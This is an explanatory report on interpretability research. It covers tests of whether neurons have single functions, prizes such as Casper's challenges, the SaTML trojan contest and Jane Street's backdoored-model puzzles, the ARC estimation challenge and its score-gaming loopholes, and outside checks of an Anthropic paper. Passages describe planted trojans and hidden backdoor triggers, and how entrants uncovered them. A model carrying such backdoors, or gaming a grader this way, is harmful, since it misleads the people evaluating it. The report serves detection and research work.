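The claim that most neurons have one main job is specific enough to test if researchers first define "one main job". They would have to decide how long a neuron's label can be, how many offshoots it can list, and how often it has to be right. Without a rule for offshoots, a researcher could call any unexpected response an offshoot after the fact. One solution is to let the label mention offshoots but count every word towards its maximum length. This would allow "Words containing 'iy', and the phrase 'do it yourself'" but rule out a list of eight unrelated topics.

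Researchers would then draw neurons at random from every layer, including ones that look impossible to interpret. They should sample neurons rather than individual poles, and examine both poles of each, since the two may pass or fail together. If 90% of 400 neurons passed, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, small enough to be useful.

The people or AI systems writing the labels would see only half of the text collection, and the graders would work with the other half. The graders would see a label and some passages, without the activations, and predict which passages activate the neuron and how strongly. They would get equal numbers of passages from each part of the activation range, plus passages on which the neuron is inactive. This would catch both errors in the invented example, where the label failed at low activations and fitted many passages on which the neuron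 was inactive.

Some graders would unknowingly get a label that belongs to another neuron in the same layer. A vague label such as "text about people" might lead to correct predictions 75% of the time for almost any neuron. If a neuron's own label does no better than another neuron's label, it doesn't describe anything specific to that neuron. As a control, the label writers would also get some fake neurons mixed in with the real ones, each made up of passages from several different neurons. If they found one main job for 60% of the fakes, a result of 90% for real neurons would be much weaker evidence for the claim.

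Researchers should also run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model and on random directions in the trained one. Earlier results suggest these controls matter. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for random directions in BERT about as often as for its neurons, and Heap and colleagues got similar description scores for SAE features from trained and random transformers. If 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B passed and so did 85% of random directions, the neurons would still be readable, but the result would not support Cammarata's view that neurons are the network's natural building blocks.

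Finally, the label writers would predict what happens when someone raises or lowers a neuron's activation. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, Cammarata himself compares neurons to control flow, the part of a program that decides which instructions run next, and recommends asking "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". A label based only on the text that activates a neuron doesn't describe this. For each intervention, graders could see the changed output and choose the neuron's label from a list of five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The changed activations should stay within the range that occurs in ordinary text, to avoid activating a dormant pathway like those Makelov and colleagues found.

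Testing every neuron this way is feasible. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of a language model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. These results show that changing a single neuron can noticeably change a model's behaviour, but they don't test whether anyone can predict the change from the neuron's label.

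Cammarata and others have already carried out several parts of such a test, mostly on other models.

| Part of the test | Closest existing work |
|---|---|
| Random sample of neurons | Cammarata's 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL |
| Full range of activations | The 2020 study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 |
| Blind annotators and random directions | Bolukbasi and colleagues, on BERT |
| Networks with random weights | Heap and colleagues, on SAE features in Pythia models |
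| New text and interventions for existing descriptions | Huang and colleagues, on GPT-2 XL |
| Intervening on every neuron in both directions | The *Neuron Persona Library*, without predictions from labels |

Nobody seems to have combined these parts on the neurons of Qwen3-32B. Other researchers could do so without Goodfire's help, because anyone can download the model. But to check the 90% figure, they would need the list of poles Cammarata audited, his label for each one and the thresholds he used. The claim that most neurons have one main job would fail if clearly fewer than half of a random sample passed. A 60% pass rate would be consistent with that claim but not with the 90% estimate.

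## What have interpretability prizes paid for, and who decided whether the work was right?

Checking a claim like Cammarata's would take many hours of skilled work, and somebody would have to decide whether the result was right. Prizes are one way to pay for this work, and since 2023 organisers have offered between $1,500 in charitable donations and $1 million. Some organisers planted an answer in a network and paid whoever found it, while others planned to judge whatever researchers discovered.

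### Two hidden labelling rules

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two small trained networks and challenged others to work out how he had labelled their training data. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he explains that he thought researchers in mechanistic interpretability too often chose tasks that suited their methods, and that he wanted to see how they did on tasks they hadn't chosen. A winning entry had to include the labelling rule, written as a program, and a justified explanation of how the network worked. Casper had the final say in judging entries. He and Neel Nanda promised a total of $1,500 to charity.

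The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes and was right on 95.58% of the test pictures. Casper's rule compared each picture with one reference picture of a "1" by adding up the differences in brightness across all pixels. Pictures with a small or large total belonged to class 1, and those in between to class 0.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it. They found that 48 of the 200 neurons in the layer before the output respond to pictures that resemble the reference, 31 respond to pictures that resemble its negative, and the other 121 do nothing useful. The network chooses class 1 if either of the first two groups is strongly active.

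Their version of the rule looks different from Casper's. They multiplied each pixel p by c − ½, where c is the same pixel in the reference picture, and added up the results. Pictures with a total in the middle range belonged to class 0. But if every reference pixel is either black (0) or white (1), then

|p − c| = c − 2p(c − ½)

so Casper's total is a constant minus twice theirs, and the two rules sort pictures in the same way. The match is only approximate in practice, because handwritten digits have some grey pixels.

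Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures. When they tested their explanation with causal scrubbing, the network kept 93–94% of its labels. Casper considered this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability.

His one regret was posting the reference picture as a hint, because someone else used it to find the rule by playing with the model, without studying its internals. If the prize had been for the rule alone, that person would have had as good a claim to it as anyone.

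### A solution without the rule

The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, and output 0 or 1. Casper's rule calculated a score, starting from zero:

1. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, divide by 8, add the remainder and subtract 5.
4. Add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and the score is now below −3.

The label was 1 if the final score was at least zero. For x = 30 and y = 20, the first step adds nothing, because 200√20 is about 894 and x² is 900. The second step subtracts 2 and the third subtracts 1, so the score is −3 and the label is 0. With y = 21, the first step adds 3 and the label changes to 1. The network trained on half of the pairs and was right on 97.27% of the rest.

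Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't find this rule, but they found that when the attention heads used the same fixed pattern for every input, the network still gave its usual answer for 92.9% of pairs. This simplified network mostly adds a stored number for x to a stored number for y and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It does this with two sets of stored numbers and outputs 1 if both totals pass. In a causal scrubbing test on the full network, about 94% of the answers were correct, compared with 98.6% normally. They concluded that the network had mostly memorised the labels of regions of the grid and filled in the gaps, so nobody could read Casper's formulas off its weights.

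Casper declared the challenge solved "with some reservations". He could have refused, since his terms required the program, and one of the challenge's main points was to show that the program was hard to find. But he thought there was little reasonable room for improvement. He still wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved edges of the regions. He also concluded, pessimistically, that if networks often fill in gaps between examples instead of learning a compact program, researchers who look for such programs will often find nothing. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't consider this a loss for interpretability, because they had wanted to know what the network was doing and they thought Casper's rule would not help anyone predict it better.

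Casper's decision seems right, because his hidden answer covered only how he had labelled the data. He didn't know which algorithm the network had learned from it. The compiled networks of Lindner and colleagues don't have this problem, because their planted answer is the circuit itself.

The second challenge also shows how much can depend on one judge. After the award, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* argued that the network does contain a coherent algorithm. For a fixed x, the correct label changes at most twice as y rises, and for x = 30 it changes only once, between y = 20 and y = 21. According to the essay, the network learns the pattern for each x and roughly where the changes occur. With all but four of its 1,024 MLP neurons set to zero, the network still gave the same answer 98.7% of the time. This result is less impressive because the four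 neurons were chosen deliberately from about 46 billion possible sets.

The essay has stronger evidence that attention matters. Letting one attention head vary normally raised agreement with the full network from 92.9% to 97.1%. Its author admits that the new explanation may also be wrong, but points out that if the first one was, causal scrubbing failed to reveal it. Casper found the new case compelling and offered another $500 donation. He had now rewarded two quite different explanations of the same network, and he couldn't use the hidden rule to tell which was better. The explanations may be partly compatible, since the network could learn a pattern for each x and still find the points of change by filling in gaps.

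### Trojans in an image network

Casper's next contest had answers that were easier to check. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an image network with 16 planted trojans, which are hidden flaws that make a network give a particular wrong label when a trigger appears in the picture. For example, adding a smiley emoji made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. The prizes totalled $8,000.

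Half of the prize money was for methods that helped people identify 12 of the trojans. Entrants submitted their code and ten machine-generated pictures or captions for each trojan. The organisers showed the pictures and captions to 100 contractors, who chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. Yun and colleagues, a competing team, beat that. But the organisers had already published these 12 triggers, so entrants could have adjusted their methods until the right object appeared.

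The other $4,000 was for four secret trojans. Entrants could use any method, but they had only one guess per trojan and had to submit their code and a brief explanation.

| Wrong label | Secret trigger | Correct entries, out of five | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 5 | None |
| Drum | Carrot | 3 | Barrel, basket |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 4 | White dog |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 3 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

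Some wrong guesses, such as boxing gloves for a punching bag, probably reflect what the network had properly learned about the label. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists Yun and colleagues and Angus Nicolson as the only entrants who found all four trojans. Each trojan had a $1,000 prize, split equally among everyone who identified it, so these two entries earned about $1,117 each.

Even here, the organisers had to use a little discretion. They accepted "wooden spoon" for the spoon. For the potted plant, they accepted "flowerpot" but rejected "Christmas tree", although some Christmas trees grow in pots.

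Both entries with perfect scores compared the trojaned network with one that had no trojans. Nicolson's method turned words into directions in the network's activations and measured how much a small step in each direction changed the score for a label. It then ranked the words by how much more they mattered to the trojaned network than to the trojan-free one. Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to draw patches that caused the wrong label without resembling it, and also used differences between the two networks' predictions. Someone who suspects a flaw in a network usually has no flawless copy to compare it with, so the perfect scores may overstate how well these methods would work in practice.

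Four of the 12 published trojans were triggered by pictures redrawn in a particular style, such as with the texture of wood grain. Casper and colleagues report that these remained hard to identify, but they can't tell whether the methods failed to reveal the styles or the contractors failed to recognise them.

### Jane Street's puzzles

A contest doesn't need a judge if anyone can check the answer by running the network. The trading firm Jane Street published such a puzzle, with all the network's weights. The network has about 2,500 layers of weights and outputs 0 for almost every text. Jane Street mentions no cash prize in its account of the puzzle, but invites people who enjoy such problems to apply for a job.

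A student named Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, so somebody must have set them by hand. The last two layers check whether a 16-byte number equals a fixed target. For each byte v and its target x, they calculate

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

which is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if every byte matches.

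Alex then tried to find a matching input with general-purpose solvers. He merged neurons that only passed values along, which reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver never finished. He made progress by considering the puzzle's designer, who would probably have chosen a function that nobody can easily reverse. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a number while revealing almost nothing about the text. Alex compared the network's activations with the results of several common hash functions and found that MD5 matched.

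He also found that the network calculated MD5 incorrectly for inputs longer than 32 characters, and spent two days tracing the error to a circuit that stored the input's length. When he wrote to Jane Street, the firm replied that the bug was unintentional. The solution was two English words separated by a space, which he found by trying pairs from a large enough word list.

The final test is objective, but it checks only the two words. Alex's understanding of the network went well beyond them and included a fact that its designers didn't know. A contest that accepted "this network calculates MD5" as the full answer would have accepted a claim that is false for long inputs.

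In February 2026 Jane Street launched a harder puzzle with three language models, each trained to behave very differently in response to a hidden trigger. Entrants received the full weights of all three models, which have 671 billion parameters each, and could read activations through an online service, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. According to Jane Street's results, as reported in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved a small warm-up model and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, but nobody fully identified the other two.

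The planted answer was again slightly inaccurate. Jane Street had trained the warm-up model to react to the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi. An entrant who reported the broader trigger would have described the model more accurately than the planted answer did.

Entrants can also study the designers instead of the network. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* credits research into the designers' interests, including their favourite bands. Its claim to have solved all three models conflicts with the official results. Ordinary training leaves no such clues about the designers, because nobody chooses what is hidden in the network.

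### Robust and spurious answers to olympiad problems

The Fields Model Initiative's 2026 *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* uses behaviour that nobody deliberately planted in the models. The models come from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an annual competition for systems that solve difficult maths problems. For each problem, the organisers choose the highest-ranked model that passes all their robustness checks and the highest-ranked model that demonstrably relies on at least one spurious pattern. They identify these patterns with counterfactual tests, which alter the input and check how the answer changes. Each entry receives one of the two models and must classify whether that model answers the problem robustly.

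The organisers rank entries by accuracy on a hidden test set. One track allows models of any size, and the other is limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for which methods such as SAEs need less computing power. The $2.2 million they mention is for the main AIMO competition, and they don't list a separate sum for interpretability. There are no results yet. Entries are due by 25 October 2026, and the organisers plan to validate the results in the first half of November and hold a workshop on 11 December.

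This scoring is automatic, but the correct answers are less certain than those for the trojans, because a model that passes every check might still rely on a pattern that nobody tested. Entrants might also win without understanding how the models reason. If the same few models come up for many problems, a method could learn to recognise the model and ignore how it solved the problem. An entry might also repeat the organisers' own checks by changing the problem and running the model again. The accuracy score can't distinguish these shortcuts from evidence about the models' reasoning, so the entrants' technical reports will matter.

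### Martian's $1 million prize

Martian, an interpretability company, is offering $1 million for research without a fixed answer, with a focus on models that write code. It names four problems with current interpretability work:

- Explanations often don't hold beyond the examples that produced them.
- Engineers rely on few of the resulting tools.
- Even the successes cover only narrow tasks.
- The methods take too much effort or computing power to apply to the largest models.

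The money funds grants for promising research and awards for completed work. Applications were due by 1 February 2026. Martian judges both by how much progress a paper could make on the four problems. For grants, this requires predicting what the research will achieve. Choosing awards can mean deciding whether a new benchmark contributes more than a new mathematical definition of a correct explanation, since Martian wants both.

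Martian sets some demanding standards. It wants researchers to compare their methods with simple alternatives such as linear probes and prompting, and to check that an intervention doesn't damage behaviour it should leave alone. It also asks for benchmarks in which the mechanism is known. It chose code partly because people can run a program and inspect each step. But this checks the program the model wrote, and a correct program doesn't show that an explanation of the model's internals is correct.

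Nine researchers, including Casper, Nanda and Leo Gao, commented on the call for proposals, but Martian doesn't say that any of them will judge the entries. It does not appear to have announced any winners, so it's too early to tell how its judges would treat a case like Casper's second challenge, in which an entry gives a good explanation but not the answer the organiser asked for.

Judges may also reward something other than correctness. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, backed the older Distill Prize for clear explanations of machine learning, partly to encourage a culture of deep understanding. A clear explanation is easier to check, but it can still be false.

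### Hidden answers and panels

| Contest | Who knows the answer | Who decides | What entrants must disclose | What they won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper's two networks | Casper knew the labelling rules, but not the learned algorithms | Casper | The rule and a justified explanation | $1,500 for charity |
| SaTML, published trojans | Organisers and entrants | 100 contractors, by multiple choice | Pictures or captions, code and a description | $4,000 |
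| SaTML, secret trojans | Organisers | Organisers | A guess, code and a brief explanation | $4,000, shared |
| Jane Street's hand-built network | Jane Street | Anyone who runs the network | Two words | No stated prize |
| AIMO Interpretability Challenge | Organisers know how the models did in their checks | An accuracy score, followed by a review | Working code and a technical report | No results yet |
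| Martian's prize | Nobody | Martian, which has not named judges | A proposal or completed research | No announced winners |

Checking entries against a hidden answer protects entrants from a judge's preferences. It also makes a weak method hard to defend, because a team that answers "boxing gloves" when the trigger is a potted plant can't argue that its pictures were insightful. But the organisers can only pay for finding what they planted or measured, and they may not know everything about their own network. They also have to decide whether to reward the answer alone. That makes judging simple, but entrants can then win by guessing or by researching the designers. If the organisers ask for an explanation as well, somebody has to assess it.

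A panel can reward discoveries that nobody anticipated, such as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's finding that their network had memorised its task. It can also reject a correct answer reached by luck. But entrants have to trust the panel, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a different one would have chosen the same winner. Judges can help by publishing their reasons, as Casper did for accepting the incomplete solution, so that readers can disagree with them about specific points.

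An automatic score doesn't depend on a panel, but it measures less. For instance, Acelas designed prize-free transformer challenges in which a program scores how closely a submitted rule or network matches held-out data. The score measures how accurate an entry is, but a lookup table could score just as well.

A prize for testing Cammarata's claim could not use a hidden answer, because nobody planted the meanings of the neurons in Qwen3-32B. But a panel would have very little to decide if the organisers set the details of the test before anyone entered.

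Funders have also started to combine the two approaches. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, plans a competition between "red teams" and "blue teams" in which the blue teams must detect deceptive behaviour in language models without knowing in advance what it is. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million per project. The funder therefore first decides which teams to support, and the blind test then shows whether their tools work. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge pays for scores and explanations separately. ARC awards some prizes for write-ups at its discretion, but each write-up must describe one entry that has already been scored, according to AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

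## What happened when one contest paid for both scores and explanations?

In the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026, entrants tried to calculate a random network's average output more accurately than sampling can with the same amount of computation. ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. They offered most of the prize money for the best scores and a smaller share for the best ideas.

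### The task and the prizes

The networks consist only of layers of ReLU neurons, with random weights and no added constants. An entry is a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average activation of every neuron in the last layer over normally distributed inputs. The grader compares these estimates with averages over about a billion runs. It multiplies the mean squared error by the share of the compute budget the program used, so a program can improve its score by being more accurate or using less compute. According to AIcrowd, the multiplier has a lower limit because otherwise a program that used very little compute could win with poor estimates. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros.

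Software called flopscope counts the arithmetic operations, so fast hardware gives no advantage. One run of a Phase 1 network takes about 4.2 million operations (2 × 32 × 256²), and the budget allows about 65,000 runs. Phase 2 uses larger networks, and its budget allows about as many runs. The figures below come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (both 2026).

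| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes for the three best scores | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |

There are also community contribution prizes, typically of $500 to $5,000, for useful feedback and public write-ups.

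ARC will probably judge the algorithmic contribution prizes by starting with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and looking for the one in which new mechanistic ideas improved performance most over known methods, according to its guidelines on AIcrowd's forum. It is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code, though a sampling method can still qualify if it depends on an interesting observation about the network's structure. ARC expected to review roughly the top ten entries, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026).

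Each write-up has to describe an entry that the grader has already scored, so nobody can win with a theory that never produced a working program. Entrants get an extra week after a phase ends to finish writing, but can't submit new code during that week.

ARC encourages entrants to use language models, partly to find out how much progress the models can make on a research problem with a clear score. But entrants who are unsure why their code works have to say so. For example, they can write that a model gave the explanation and say whether and how they validated it. The judges may skip an entry if they notice dubious claims without such a label. The rule is necessary because many entrants delegated most of the work to models. One of them submitted an 82-page report without opening a code editor during the contest, according to jamesrahenry, another participant.

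### Sampling led Phase 1

When Hilton and colleagues announced the contest, they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. But AIcrowd later reported that the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. This is evidence that mechanistic methods were further behind at this depth than ARC had hoped. It doesn't refute the prediction, which was about the best possible algorithms rather than the best ones people would find in a summer.

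The organisers have published little else about the results. The most detailed account is *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the public write-ups made with the help of a language model. jamesrahenry's own entry finished 133rd of 311. Most of the figures in the census are the entrants' own measurements. Some entrants corrected it in the comments, but nobody appears to have checked all of it independently.

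Many of the published improvements came from choosing the sampled inputs better. Because these networks have no added constants, doubling every input doubles every output. Entrants could therefore average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Three teams independently found the same 66,048 very evenly spread directions, made up of 129 sets that each contain 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Team SOX instead identified neurons that were almost always on or almost always off, and used its samples for the rest.

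The table gives errors and scores on the public leaderboard in units of 10⁻⁷, and lower is better. An error of 1.9 in these units means that a typical estimate is wrong by about 0.0004.

| Entry | Method | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain sampling with the whole budget | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Team SOX | Sampling focused on uncertain neurons | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| pranay212 | Evenly spread directions with Team SOX's method | 1.5 | 1.2 |
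| kaileh57 | Evenly spread directions | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| Team Puffi, first entry | Evenly spread directions with a calculated correction | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Calculation without sampling | 26.6 | 16.5 |

ARC's own cumulant method did badly on networks this deep. One entrant found that the method's third-order version gave a 46-fold gain with 4 layers but only a 1.3-fold gain with 32. Team Puffi's measurements imply that the method's error at 32 layers was about 35 times the error from using evenly spread directions. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB.

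Calculation was still useful for correcting samples. Team Puffi calculated averages for layer 9, compared them with the averages in its samples, and used the difference to adjust its estimates for the last layer. This reduced the error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval about 8% to 26%) and improved the estimates for 34 of 50 networks. This seems close to what ARC wants to reward, although the method still relies mostly on sampling.

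### Why most good entries stayed secret

About 20 participants had published their methods by mid-August. One of them, jamesrahenry, looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. jamesrahenry concluded that prizes for scores encourage participants to keep their methods to themselves, while prizes for contributions encourage them to publish.

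Publishing had a drawback for teams because it helped their rivals. Team SOX described its method on the forum, and pranay212 used it, credited the team and got a better score. This was good for ARC, which wanted people to build on each other's work, but Team SOX lost its lead over other published entries. Any team that published after Phase 1 also gave its rivals a method they could adapt for Phase 2, which had twice the prize money.

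Only the winners have to release their code, and only after the contest. If they don't release it under an open-source licence, they give up the prize. Entrants can already send their write-ups to the organisers by private email, so a future contest could ask every highly ranked team for a confidential description. The organisers would then know what produced the leading scores without revealing it to rivals.

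Such descriptions would have been useful in Phase 1, when two entries led the public leaderboard for a time with scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, far better than any published method could explain. Their authors published nothing about them. Both entries disappeared when the organisers rescored the leaderboard, and one author's other entry then ranked near the middle. As jamesrahenry pointed out, the rescoring removed the anomaly without explaining it.

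The new leader's score is also surprising, because jamesrahenry estimates that it is about five times better than the evenly spread directions should allow. Two teams had found that unequal weights for the 129 sets could reduce the error by about that much, but only if they chose the weights by looking at the right answers. The leader may have found a legitimate way to choose the weights, or may be doing something else.

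### Ways to improve a score without a better method

Hilton and colleagues warned from the start that entrants could hack flopscope, the compute counter, for instance by changing the counts held in memory. The counter also had less obvious errors. One participant discovered that it did not count the additions in a certain kind of operation, which roughly doubled the effective compute budget. The participant used the bug, then disclosed it and declared their own top-ten score invalid. Another participant had audited the standard operations and found none that were undercounted in this way, so an audit that finds nothing may have missed a faulty operation.

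In Phase 1, programs could also do calculations outside flopscope. The grader converted the time those calculations took into operations at an unfavourable rate, but time measurements are less exact than operation counts and vary between runs.

An entry could also score better by reproducing the grader's sampling errors. The grader's averages come from about a billion random inputs, so they are slightly wrong. Suppose a neuron's true average is 0.50000 and the grader's sample gives 0.50001. A program that outputs 0.50001 gets a better score than one that outputs 0.50000. Two participants estimated the mean squared error of the grader's averages at about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Errors this small hardly matter for an entry with an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷, but they do matter for the two entries that the organisers removed.

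A program can benefit from such mistakes only if it has information about the specific networks in the test. Every entry faced the same 50 public networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out a suspicious entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. The entry might have recognised the public networks and treated them differently, but the pattern alone doesn't prove this.

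The 50 public networks in the leaderboard set were also unusually easy. A participant called keenanpepper drew 20,000 random samples from the full public collection of networks, and only 0.19% were at least as easy on average as the leaderboard set. The hardest networks, which the leaderboard set lacked, accounted for about 36% of the total error in the full collection. A method that fails on hard networks could therefore look better than it is. To guard against such failures, pranay212 used 56,000 pairs of directions instead of 65,536. The larger number was more accurate in tests but left too little spare budget for hard networks, where a single failure would outweigh the average gain.

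### New networks and stricter rules

Prizes for scores will depend entirely on a new test. As AIcrowd explained in a reply to marius_binner, each team can select up to two entries from Phase 1, and the organisers will run them on random networks that nobody has seen. They will use enough networks to distinguish entries with similar scores.

This is a good remedy for stored answers, copying of the grader's mistakes and the easy leaderboard set. The new averages will also contain sampling errors, but no entrant can know them in advance, so they should raise every entry's expected error by the same amount. The test will not catch a program that undercounts its own operations, because undercounting works on any network.

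For Phase 2, the organisers therefore required entrants to do all calculations through flopscope. AIcrowd prohibits compiled code, other numerical libraries and parallel processing. A program can spend at most 0.4 seconds per network outside flopscope to select the next operation, and doing meaningful calculation in that time can lead to disqualification. Automated checks examine every entry, and a person reviews any unresolved cases.

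These rules don't help if flopscope undercounts the compute an operation uses. AIcrowd planned to fix some of the errors that participants had reported and rescore the affected entries before teams chose their final ones. This is fairer than leaving those errors in, but it changes the compute counts that entrants had already optimised their programs for.

Programs can still include data files, and entrants can train them on as many random networks as they like before the contest. AIcrowd says it has no way to track this computation. A trained program should do well on new networks of the same kind, so the final test can't show whether a program relies on a theory or a good statistical fit. ARC considers trained programs less likely to win the contribution prize.

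AIcrowd and ARC do not appear to have announced the winners of either phase. They planned to announce the results on 1 October 2026, but later moved the Phase 2 deadline from 19 September to 17 October. A participant's forum post says the winners will be announced on 15 November. The new tests for Phase 1 were still in progress when Phase 2 opened. The public rankings are provisional until the winners are announced.

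### How much a good score says about understanding

A good score on new networks would be strong evidence that a program can estimate averages for random networks of that size within the budget, but much weaker evidence that its designer knows why it works. For example, pscamillo found that multiplying the results of a simple formula-based method by 0.9921 cut its error by about two thirds. Another team independently arrived at 0.99278. According to jamesrahenry, nobody has been able to derive this constant.

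Designers can also be wrong about why their own programs work. One team trained an estimator that included a sophisticated learned mechanism on half a million random networks. When the team later deleted the mechanism, the result changed only in the fifth significant figure, although the mechanism had used 61% of the computation. A write-up that credited the score to this mechanism would have been false, and readers could not have detected the mistake from the score.

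The evenly spread directions had a similar problem. The entrant ely2sh found that their own version contained only 128 of the 129 sets, so it lacked the mathematical property that supposedly made it work. Adding the missing set reduced the error by less than 1%. ely2sh attributes the success to how evenly the sets are spread relative to one another, and proved that this arrangement is the best for combinations of such sets in an idealised, infinitely wide network. But Team Puffi measured an improvement of about 19% from adding the missing set, and the two teams have not resolved the disagreement.

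Some of the most informative work had ordinary or poor scores. Team Puffi's entry without sampling scored about 18 times worse than its other entry, yet its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method on the same networks. When the team turned off the new part of its method, the error nearly tripled, which is good evidence that the new part was responsible for much of the gain. This entry could do well under ARC's criteria because the improvement came from a mechanistic idea, but the judges may never consider it if they read only the write-ups of the top ten.

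Another entrant, trim_qewas, measured how much an estimator would improve if one of its internal quantities were exactly right. That improvement is the most anyone could gain by improving that quantity. By this test, even a perfect version of the standard formulas would have placed only about fifth in Phase 1. Knowing this limit is probably more useful to a researcher deciding what to work on next than a slightly better score.

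The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. This is reasonable for a research contest, but it means a mechanistic method could win with 16 layers either because of a new idea or because ARC's existing approach suits networks of this shape. Judges could tell which by running ARC's earlier method and the best sampling method on the same networks. ARC told participants in July that it planned to build a strong sampling baseline for such comparisons.

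## Who checks published claims, and who pays for the checking?

ARC reruns contest entries on new networks before it awards prizes for scores, but nobody routinely does the same for published interpretability research. Conference reviewers mostly judge a paper by reading it, and many influential claims appear without formal review. Bricken and colleagues published their work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Anthropic's own research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Cammarata published his claim about neurons as an essay. Other researchers post preprints before reviewers have seen them.

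Formal review doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other about how small networks learn group multiplication, a generalisation of modular addition. In 2025 a third paper found that both explanations were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

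An outsider needs the model's weights, the code, the data and enough computing power to rerun an experiment. The weights are the hardest to replace. Someone without the code can often rewrite it from a good description, and can collect similar data and rent computers, but nobody can recreate the weights of a closed model. Makelov, Miller and others could retest the indirect-object circuit because OpenAI had released GPT-2 small.

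### A finding about Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) makes its main claims about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. It reports that the model has a small set of internal representations that it can talk about and reason with, while most of its processing happens without them. The paper compares this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information consciously accessible in the brain.

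They find these representations with a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the residual stream in layer ℓ affects the residual stream in the final layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream in layer ℓ at position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts is supposed to separate what the model can generally put into words from what happens to affect its output in one context.

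Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe an experiment in which researchers swapped Claude's representation of "Spanish" for "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. Claude then identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

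Anthropic's plain-language summary states the claim more strongly than Gurnee and colleagues do. They write that the model "struggles" with more complex internal reasoning when they suppress these representations, while the summary says Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

### What outsiders could repeat

People who use Claude can't see its residual stream, so they can't calculate the lens or repeat the swaps on it, but they can try the method on open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, hosts readouts for some of these, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction. The most thorough attempt in the commentaries is by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They worked from an advance draft and tested Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts of 128 tokens to calculate the lens. Nanda estimates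 that even 10 such prompts are enough for the method to work well, so computing power is not the main obstacle.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping concepts to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think about a concept during another task | Moderate success |
| Dividing the layers into distinct bands | Similar pattern, but less clear |
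| Tests with several languages and with typos | Replicated |
| Finding words associated with a text | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Swapping an intermediate step in a chain of facts | Swapping the final answer worked better |

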